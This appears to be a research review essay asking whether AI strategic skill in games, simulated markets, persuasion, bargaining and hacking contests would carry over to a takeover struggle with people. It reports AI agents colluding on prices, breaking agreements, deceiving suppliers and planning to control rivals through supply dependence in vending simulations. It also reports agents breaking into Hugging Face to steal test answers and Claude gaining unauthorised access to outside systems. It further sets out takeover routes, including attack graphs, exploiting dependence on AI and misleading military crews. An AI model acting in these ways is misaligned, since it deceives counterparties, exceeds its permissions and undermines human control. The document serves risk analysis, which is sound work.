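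Agents do much better when they can prepare between games. AAArena, the contest in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, is based on an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University. An agent can play up to 128 practice matches between rewrites of its program and make up to 16 attempts against the whole archive for that game. Only its best attempt counts. Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, came first in six of the twelve games. In the other six, the best placing by any of the seven models tested ranged from 2nd to 15th.

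The model GLM-5.3 climbed from 41st to 2nd in a game called Dorado, in which two players mine gold, hire heroes and attack each other's base. Its biggest steps were:

1. It stopped sending several heroes to the same mine, since a mine pays only at the rate of its best miner, and kept track of when each mine was open. This took it to 14th.
2. It spent its upgrades on two heroes while protecting its income from mining, and rose to 3rd.
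3. It allowed a lone hero to counterattack only after the enemy had kept up an attack for some time, and reached 2nd.

Two other ideas sent it down to 46th and 43rd, and each time it went back to its best version. Most of the climb came from running the economy properly, and only the last step depended much on what an opponent was doing. The agents struggled with complicated rules, coming first in five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the six with the longest. The rules of the most complicated game are about four times as long as those of chess.

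The human-written programs in AAArena are frozen, so their authors can't study the agent's replays and revise them. Like KataGo's attackers, the agent has the advantage of a fixed target and many attempts. First place means that an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in a field of good programs, though their authors might have fixed those weaknesses given the chance.

### Rival sellers in Vending-Bench Arena

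Rivals in a market can also be partners. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and answers customers. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

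Inc. Russia describes the round from July 2026, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in six runs. The models knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones. They could complain to a management that accepted every complaint but never acted on them. In one run, Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15 for drinks that had cost them $1.50 a bottle. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its profit on each bottle by less than 2%, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus matched the price the next day, and Sol then asked the management to punish Opus for breaking the agreement.

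A price-fixing agreement has the same weakness as the Diner's Dilemma, because every member gains by quietly breaking it. Opus joined or proposed price-fixing in all six runs and broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Opus also sold goods wholesale to its rivals at a discount, on condition that they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused.

Despite all this scheming, Opus finished second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) put Opus first with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone. Sol averaged $9,619 alone, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, so it may have been better than Opus at competing but worse at running a machine alone, though the margins of error on the two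 solo scores overlap.

By September the companies had newer models, and the collusion had stopped. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four Arena games, of which GPT-6 Sol won three.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

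Sol led in both settings, so much of its Arena lead may reflect only that it runs a vending machine well. The drop in a model's earnings between working alone and competing in Arena is closer to a measure of strategic ability, because it compares the model with itself when rivals are present. Opus 5.5 did best by that measure, but four games are too few to rely on, and a model that earns less alone may also have less to lose to a competitor.

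The three newer models finished with about $26,600 in total, compared with about $17,600 for the three that fixed prices in July. The newer models earned more without a cartel, but this doesn't establish that cartels lose money, because the two groups were made up of different models. All three newer models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries.

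### Collusion and weaker rivals

Claude models' willingness to collude has risen and fallen between versions, with little connection to their profits. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in an early Arena contest, sent rivals to expensive suppliers, and sold stock at a markup to rivals that had run short. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this later model joined fewer cartels and earned less. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the still later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

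Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This is the most strategic idea in these experiments, because it would give Fable 5 control over a rival's later choices. Outsiders would also find it hard to spot, since each delivery would look like ordinary trade.

It is less clear how much strong models gain from weaker ones. Kimi K3 ended the July round with less than half as much money as either rival. It may have lost money to them or run its own machine badly. Comparing how a weak model does against strong rivals and against copies of itself would help to distinguish these explanations.

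Language models have fixed prices in simulated auctions as well as when running vending machines. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the selling agents could message one another. One proposed that they all ask for $102 to raise the clearing price. Another suggested taking turns, with the others asking for more so that its own offer would find a buyer, and a different seller benefiting in the next round. Gemini 2.5 Pro urged its fellow sellers to "stay firm and not undercut".

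According to Inc. Russia, the models in Vending-Bench knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers regard the benchmark more as a source of individual observations than as a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, still takes the behaviour seriously, because nobody has established that current models can tell a game from real life, as people can.

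The profits are also low by human standards. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate, which was calculated rather than measured from human play, that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. That is roughly four times the $15,515 that GPT-6 Astra averaged when playing alone. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Listings from December 2026 include Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503. These businesses had to compete for every customer, whereas the simulated vending machine is on a busy street where customers already pass by.

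## Does strategic ability shown in games carry over to contests with people and institutions?

The contests described so far are mostly closed, meaning that the rules don't change, everyone knows what counts as winning, and most of the opponents are programs. In a struggle between an AI and a government, officials could pass a new law, ask another country for help or cut the power to a building, and no test harness could list every move open to them. The question is whether skill in closed contests predicts success in open ones, where the opponents are people and institutions.

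Game results could predict a model's success elsewhere even if practising games did not improve its other skills. If general ability helps a model both to win at Diplomacy and to persuade voters, the best Diplomacy player will tend to be the best persuader too. Whether practice at games makes a model better at dealing with people is a separate question. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction directly by checking whether the models that win at games also win contests against people. The available evidence consists of arguments about how models learn, experiments that train models on games, and separate trials of persuasion, bargaining and hacking.

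### Learning about people from records

An AI that improved quickly inside a data centre would know people mostly from records of what they had written and said. Those records can show how a minister answered one offer, but not how she would have answered a different one. A program learning Go, by contrast, can return to the same position many times and try a different move each time.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it at once in a simulator that always responds the same way. Programming is grindable because every copy can have its own identical set of files. Checking whether an agent has bought something online is easy, but the task is not grindable, because Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. The essay gives this as one reason AI has improved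 more slowly at using ordinary websites and applications than at programming. A trade negotiation is even harder to practise, because it can take years and nobody can restart it.

The amount of data that models need makes the problem worse. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. It adds that developers need examples from hundreds of human experts for each skill they want a model to master. Developers could not hire that many experts for a skill such as overthrowing governments.

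Christiano replied, in the interview with Patel, that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. On this view, its success would depend on how fast it learns after deployment, not on how much it knows about people beforehand. Similarly, a diplomat posted to an unfamiliar country can become useful without a thousand practice negotiations.

In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel raised a related doubt with Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Patel argued that AIs designing their own successors will need to know whether a new model can outmanoeuvre a politician like Lyndon Johnson or negotiate a trade deal, and that no test inside a data centre can establish this. Greenblatt expects skills learned from training on a wide variety of tasks with unusual goals to transfer fairly well. He added that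 developers could watch a model for a few days in unfamiliar real settings and infer how it would do over longer periods. He thinks AI will probably outdo people at every job, including politics, within about a year of fully automating AI research.

The inference is weakest when it extends from a few days to longer periods. Gemini's reversal between short and long games of So Long Sucker suggests that a few days of observation could give quite the wrong impression of how a model would manage a rivalry lasting years.

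In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives reasons to expect that AI's abilities will carry over between fields, but unevenly. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the same methods then proved useful in many other fields. Yet Patel observes that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't replace a video editor. AI's political ability might improve along with its other abilities and still lag well behind its ability in mathematics.

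Whether an AI can learn to win contests with people depends largely on how many mistakes it must make while learning and who notices them. It could learn diplomacy by trial and error in ordinary business negotiations, where a failed deal alarms nobody. It would have far fewer chances to practise seizing a data centre, because a failed attempt would cause alarm.

### How far do the gains from game training reach?

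He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, trained a small language model on games and then tested it on games it had not seen. Their method rewards the model for understanding its opponent as well as for winning:

1. Before each move, the model writes down what it thinks the opponent was trying to do last turn, what the opponent expects it to do now, what it intends to do, and what the opponent will do next.
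2. The other player in training writes the same kind of notes.
3. A judge, which is the untrained version of the model, compares the guesses with the opponent's actual notes and next move, and scores each match from 0 to 1.
4. Training reinforces the reasoning and moves that do well on a combination of this score and the result of the game.

He and colleagues trained a version of the model on each of three simple two-player games, then tested each version on a harder, related game. The table gives scores on a 100-point scale, averaged across moving first and second and across the opponent strengths tested.

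| Game | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses (trained) | 67.6 | 80.8 | 13.2 |
| Connect Four (unseen) | 60.3 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Kuhn poker (trained) | 70.4 | 92.3 | 21.8 |
| Leduc hold'em poker (unseen) | 58.8 | 68.4 | 9.6 |
| MiniHanabi (trained) | 58.5 | 80.2 | 21.7 |
| SimpleHanabi (unseen) | 55.5 | 68.6 | 13.1 |

Between about 45% and 85% of the gain carried over to other games, so the training taught the model more than how to play one game. But the other games were similar to the ones it had practised. After poker it was tested on another kind of poker, and after noughts and crosses on another game about making lines. None of the games had more than two players, and the main tests included no negotiation and no task outside games.

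Other results in the same experiment suggest that general ability matters more. GPT-5-mini, a commercial model without this training, scored higher than the trained model in all three unseen games. A model trained with SPIRAL, an earlier self-play method, did worse at both kinds of poker than the ordinary model of the same size. Training a model against copies of itself therefore does not always improve its play, even in other games.

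The method would also be hard to use on human opponents, because training requires a record of the opponent's private thoughts. People rarely write these down, and a government planning to shut down an AI would have good reason not to.

### Persuasion trials against skilled people

The most extensive comparison of AI with skilled people is about persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. Each persuader was either a person or a leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

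| Human persuaders | Number | Points of agreement gained, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then gained 9.7 points, the best human result, but still trailed the AI in that round by 4.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, and none did better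 than the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.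 Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

Judged with equal resources, the AI was about as skilled as the coached debaters. Outside an experiment nobody would slow it down, so people would face the larger advantage it has at full speed.

The trials also tested only part of what a political strategist does. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI which strategy to follow. It was to supply information in the policy experiments and to explain what a donation achieves in the charity experiment. The results therefore show that models can carry out a good persuasive strategy, but not that they can find one. Success also did not depend much on understanding the individual. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that factual richness added more to persuasion than personalisation, on which the findings conflict.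 AI may be able to out-persuade people without closely modelling each person it addresses, much as Ataraxos beat Niemeijer at Stratego without studying him.

The AI did not face a full opponent in these conversations. The listener had no strong reason to resist, and no rival persuader answered the AI's claims afterwards, as the other side would in an election or a cabinet dispute. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A brief effect may be enough when the AI needs a single action, such as a guard opening a door, but not when it needs to keep an alliance together for years.

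AI can also steer what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose one of five books. In the least effective of five conditions, 22% picked a sponsored book, about the rate expected by chance. In the most effective, 61% did. The trial did not compare the AI with a human salesperson.

Persuasion is a partial exception to the argument about records, because a short conversation is easy to repeat. Developers can't replay a conversation with the same person, but they can run thousands of similar ones and measure what worked. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

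### Bargaining

Models have looked much weaker at bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared people with small OpenAI models in a sale where both sides could accept any price from about $225,000 to $235,000. People opened near the middle and settled at $230,000. The models acting as buyers all opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. That can be a strong opening if the buyer then concedes slowly, but GPT-4.1-mini conceded readily, scoring 0.008 on an index of rigidity where people scored between 0.64 and 0.72. Several of the models acting as sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, despite instructions not to.

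Knowing more about the other side doesn't necessarily fix this. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models bargain over deals with several terms and told some of them what their partner wanted. The informed models understood these preferences early and accurately, but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered what the partner valued without asking for something they wanted in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final deal. Requiring the models to name what they wanted for each concession made their individual turns look more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Rewarding a model for predicting its opponent, as methods like Strat-Reasoner do, may therefore not teach it to profit from the prediction.

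A group's total gain is a poor measure of strategic ability, because a player who gives everything away can still add to it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had people, language models and agents built on statistical decision rules play the same trading game. According to the review *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), groups of people and groups of models created about the same total gain, although the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama did well among copies of itself but lost heavily to models that took advantage of it.

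One possible reason chatbots do better at persuasion than at bargaining is that developers train them to be agreeable and to share information freely, which would help in a conversation about policy but hurt in a sale. If so, the poor bargaining results may partly reflect the models' tendencies rather than their ability, and different instructions or training could change them quickly. The persuasion trials also used much stronger models than *LLM Rationalis?* did, so part of the contrast may be due to progress in the models.

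### Hacking contests with and without defenders

Computer security offers the clearest comparison between tasks with and without an opponent. In the usual hacking contest, called capture the flag, teams search deliberately vulnerable systems for hidden pieces of text. The teams race one another, but nobody repairs the systems or locks the teams out while they work.

AI does very well under these conditions. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) describes an autonomous system that won a contest at Florida State University in November 2025 with 215 points, ahead of the two best human teams, which scored 205 and 200. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested twelve combinations of models and harnesses on the challenges from another live contest. The best combination would have placed second among the top ten human teams, at a cost of $96.32.

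In hacking contests, the best human teams can still compete with teams that use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Across all participants, the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but among the top 5% the ratio was only 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, according to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*. Some of the AI teams' overall lead may also have come from the skill of their human members. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest used agents, while weaker teams mostly did not.

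AI has ranked lower in contests with an active opponent. In February 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in a regional contest where teams defended networks for eight hours against human attackers, who could adapt to whatever Claude did. Claude came 10th of 28. In a similar contest in 2026, Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents defended a network with little human help and came 7th of 11. The other teams had eight students each. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that the two people attacking Anthropic's team also used AI agents, which they supervised closely.

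Something other than active opponents may have caused the difference in these placings. Claude was defending in the contests with opponents, while AI was attacking in the others, and defending may be the harder job. The models were also of different ages. In the 2026 contest, different teams faced different attackers, so a team's rank depended partly on which attackers it faced. An experimenter could isolate the effect of an active opponent by having the same agents attack the same network twice, once with a defender and once without.

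Such experiments are becoming more urgent as easier tests stop distinguishing between strong systems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be approaching saturation, and recommends adding active defenders. RAND also saw one model use progress that another model had made against a target. Agents can therefore help one another without planning to, and if a defender only partly repairs the damage from one attack, the next may be easier.

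Real incidents in 2026 went further than the contests. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #178*. Anthropic later found three cases in 141,006 test runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reported a similar case from its own tests. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that many agents with a common aim can get past a real organisation's defences, but not that they could win over people with different interests or outlast defenders determined to remove them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks the incident was close to how a takeover attempt would go, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim at complete control. OpenAI still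 managed to quarantine the model's weights and delay training, according to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*.

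## Could better strategy overcome humanity's numbers, resources and AI tools?

Humanity has about eight billion people, controls the factories, power stations and armed forces, and will have AI systems of its own. The essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the idea that humanity has all the power today, so it can lose it only by making a mistake. People who doubt that an AI takeover could succeed think even a much better strategist would struggle to cause a big enough mistake and exploit it before people recovered.

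### Long-range planning in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to have little advantage at the long-term strategy needed to lead a company or a country. They accept that AI may come to far exceed people at many tasks, and they expect it to be extremely useful for short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing software. People can judge a bridge design as soon as it is finished, but they have to wait for a national strategy to play out before they can judge it.

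Their reason is that the world is chaotic. Powerful weather models easily beat simple rules of thumb for the next few days, but for a date several months away they do no better than the seasonal average. Companies and countries consist of many people reacting to one another, so Barak and Edelman expect that beyond some point in the future, extra intelligence will not help predict what they do either.

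They also object to picturing the contest as humans against AI. They imagine two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both firms have excellent engineering, so the AI firm wins only if its chief executive is much better at strategy. By the same reasoning, an AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people equipped with AIs that do only short-term tasks.

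However, a strategist who can keep revising a plan doesn't need long forecasts. A commander who updates her orders every hour has to predict only the next few hours, and Barak and Edelman agree that better analysis helps over that span. If chaos makes five-year plans worthless for both sides, the advantage goes to whoever reacts better to surprises. A strategist can also make the future easier to predict by limiting what an opponent can do. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies, which would have left that competitor with fewer possible moves.

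One reader replied to Barak and Edelman that an AI needs only one brilliant plan to work, so the two would have to rule out every such plan. But the AI also has to know beforehand which plan will work, and chaos makes that hard, especially for a plan that must stay secret for years, since a single accident could expose it.

### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman support their argument with data from Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests to the men's later jobs.

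| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

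Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean, but they score lower than doctors. They add that companies, which pay chief executives so much, would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped.

The table also contains evidence against their theory, because the average score among chief executives rises with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85. Running a larger company means dealing with more people and probably planning further ahead, so if their theory were right, intelligence should matter less there.

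We would also expect a moderate average score if intelligence were one useful quality among several. Suppose the heads of large companies are three standard deviations above average in whatever skill gets people those jobs, and that this skill correlates at 0.28 with the test score. Their average score would then be 3 × 0.28, or 0.84, almost exactly the Swedish figure. At that correlation, test scores account for about 8% of the variance in the skill. The data therefore support the claim that other qualities matter more among human leaders, but they don't show that more intelligence would add nothing.

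The sample also included no minds far outside the human range, so the data provide no evidence about them. An army test taken in youth measures reasoning, not the ability to predict a rival or hold an alliance together.

### Which premises has AI progress overtaken?

By 2022, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had achieved little outside games. Barak and Edelman thought a basic reason was that, if any action might lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of actions. With a 1% risk at each step, an agent would get through 100 steps 37% of the time, but through 1,000 steps only once in about 23,000 attempts.

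Models now run Andon Labs' simulated vending machine at a profit for a whole year, so they must be able to recover from most of their mistakes. But they still earn far less than Andon Labs thinks a person could. Barak and Edelman expected AI to be worse at running a business than at engineering, and so far that prediction has held up better than their reason for it.

They also expected AIs with short-term goals to be safe tools for the human side. For example, an AI programmer might also write the tests for its future work. They saw no reason to worry that it would write a faulty test now to earn easy rewards later, because its training rewards each task separately. That may be right, but a short-term goal can still lead an AI to attack an outside organisation, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.

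It is also less clear what the human chief executive would contribute. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that tournaments for such teams faded once the human partner was no longer needed. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* dates this to around 2013. If the same happened in business strategy, the human chief executive would do best to accept whatever the AI adviser recommended. The two firms would then differ mainly in whether their AIs were loyal to people.

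### Armed forces that need crews

An AI might be a brilliant strategist and still lack an army. Steckler (2026), a former US Army company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and vehicles. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of this equipment, even if the swarm controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

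An AI that wanted military force could take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or threaten armed forces into standing down. Steckler sees obstacles to all three. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People guard and operate most of the equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. Even today's drones need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

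Armed forces also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, identifies eight bottlenecks to military use of AI, with autonomous drones as the case study. An AI might overcome any one bottleneck, but Steckler thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them, especially as the world becomes more alert to the danger.

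The chance that a takeover with several steps succeeds depends on whether the steps are independent. Suppose a takeover needs five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, all five succeed about 3% of the time. But one hidden fact, such as how capable the AI is, could affect every step. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI is so capable that each step succeeds 90% of the time, and that otherwise each step succeeds about 33% of the time. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but all five now succeed about 18% of the time.

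An AI might also have several routes. With three independent routes, each with a 3% chance of working, at least one would work about 9% of the time. Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, recommends a method from computer security that maps which steps make others possible, instead of estimating the chance of a single scenario. Such maps also help defenders, because most routes begin with an AI running unsupervised, and preventing that would block many of them at once.

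The strongest routes rely on people coming to depend on AI, so an AI wouldn't have to capture equipment such as helicopters. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, describes a swarm of agents that first gains control of an AI company and of the development of later systems. If governments and armed forces have come to depend on those systems, the swarm can then seize hard power. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* considers people handing critical infrastructure to AI, which would make a seizure unnecessary.

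The US military already depends on AI to some extent. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), US Central Command used Claude through Palantir's Maven system during Operation Epic Fury. This is compatible with Steckler's floppy disks, because an army can adopt new planning software long before it replaces its tanks. Crews follow orders, so an AI that supplied the intelligence behind those orders could misdirect a helicopter even if it had no way to hack the helicopter itself.

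Human crews may notice such a deception. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer warning of five incoming American missiles. As Rodriguez recounts, he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and correctly judged the warning false. But that warning came from a fault, and a deceiver who knew how Petrov thought would have shown him a more believable number of missiles.

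War also offers evidence that better information and analysis don't guarantee victory. Arquilla (2026) concludes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that American air power failed against Iran even with help from AI. People still chose the aims of that war, so the failure may reflect their judgment more than the AI's ability. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that leaders who famously outwitted their rivals usually took risks that nobody could have known were wise beforehand. It also predicts that a military AI will have blind spots its enemies could exploit, as attackers did with KataGo's.

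If Steckler is right, AIs may be less likely to attempt a takeover, as well as less likely to succeed. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* notes that the classic arguments rely heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and in many ways. An AI that expects to fail has more reason to behave, or to settle for a smaller gain.

### The limits of forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades while people and organisations stay in control. They doubt that AI could be much more intelligent than people using AI, and they think power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence.

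*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, quotes two predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events such as elections. The other is that it will not outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think chance limits success in both areas, and that people are already close to that limit.

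AI Futures Project agrees that there is a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Researchers found individuals who forecast politics better than the professional pundits who might have seemed the best in 1980, and then built teams that did better still.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) puts forecasters on a single scale. It says the figures are approximate and some are guesses.

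| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who always answers 50% | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without extra software | 20 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

The essay makes three rough guesses at the highest score AI could reach, based on past improvements in forecasting and chess: 56, 65 and 85. If a betting market gave a 50% chance to an event that will happen, forecasters with those scores would, on average, give it 54%, 56% and 62%. The author leans towards thinking that AI will go far beyond the best people, but even the highest of these scores is far from perfect foresight.

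The prediction that AI will not outperform the best human forecasters has not yet failed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which expects AI only to match them by mid-2027. Dan Schwarz, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI is at least competitive with people and teams. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* replies that nobody has run a proper contest against its certified forecasters, whose services it sells. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that a leading test includes many questions about interest rates, share prices and temperatures, where AI has plenty of past data to learn from. There would be few precedents to learn from in a struggle between an AI and a government.

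A small advantage in forecasting helps more when an agent can use it many times. An agent with a 54% chance of winning an even bet is barely better than a coin flip on a single bet, but after 1,000 independent bets of the same size, it has a more than 99% chance of being ahead. An AI could therefore grow rich through thousands of small trades with only a slight advantage. The same advantage would help much less in an open attempt to seize power, which is more like a single bet because failure would alert everyone.

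The persuasion prediction is harder to judge. AI has been more persuasive than skilled people on policy and charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such tests don't show that AI could get someone to do something dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, but these cases don't show how often AI could persuade a guard or an officer to act against their own interests, or whether a person would be better at it.

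An AI recruiting allies may not need that kind of persuasion. It could pay a contractor well for ordinary work, or offer a weak government useful intelligence about its neighbour. Both would be acting in what they saw as their own interest, even if the result was bad for everyone. The AI could therefore build a coalition even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion.

They also argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Doctors may already be using AI while their hospital is still deciding whether to buy a tool.

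Narayanan still holds the main view, but *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that it applies unless there is a sudden break, for example because AI begins to improve itself. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with Mounk, Narayanan explains that many things have to go right before a new ability changes the economy. But an AI attempting a takeover would need to control only a few important organisations, not change the whole economy, and AI companies are among the fastest to adopt their own products.

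### Copying the other side's strategy

If an AI found a very good strategy, people might be able to use it too. Mathematicians use a similar idea, called *strategy stealing*, to prove that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

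Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* applies the idea to AI. Suppose an AI with hostile goals controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. The researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should expect the same share, so people should end up with 99% of the influence. This argument relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a similar-sized group of people can use an equivalent one.

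The assumption requires people to have AI systems that are about as capable as the hostile one and that do what people want. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* sorts Christiano's own list of problems into groups:

- **Goals that are easy to check.** Developers can more easily train an AI to make money, which anyone can count, than to make people's lives go well. The same is true of building institutions.
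- **Coordination.** Agents find it easier to cooperate on a simple goal than on a complicated one.
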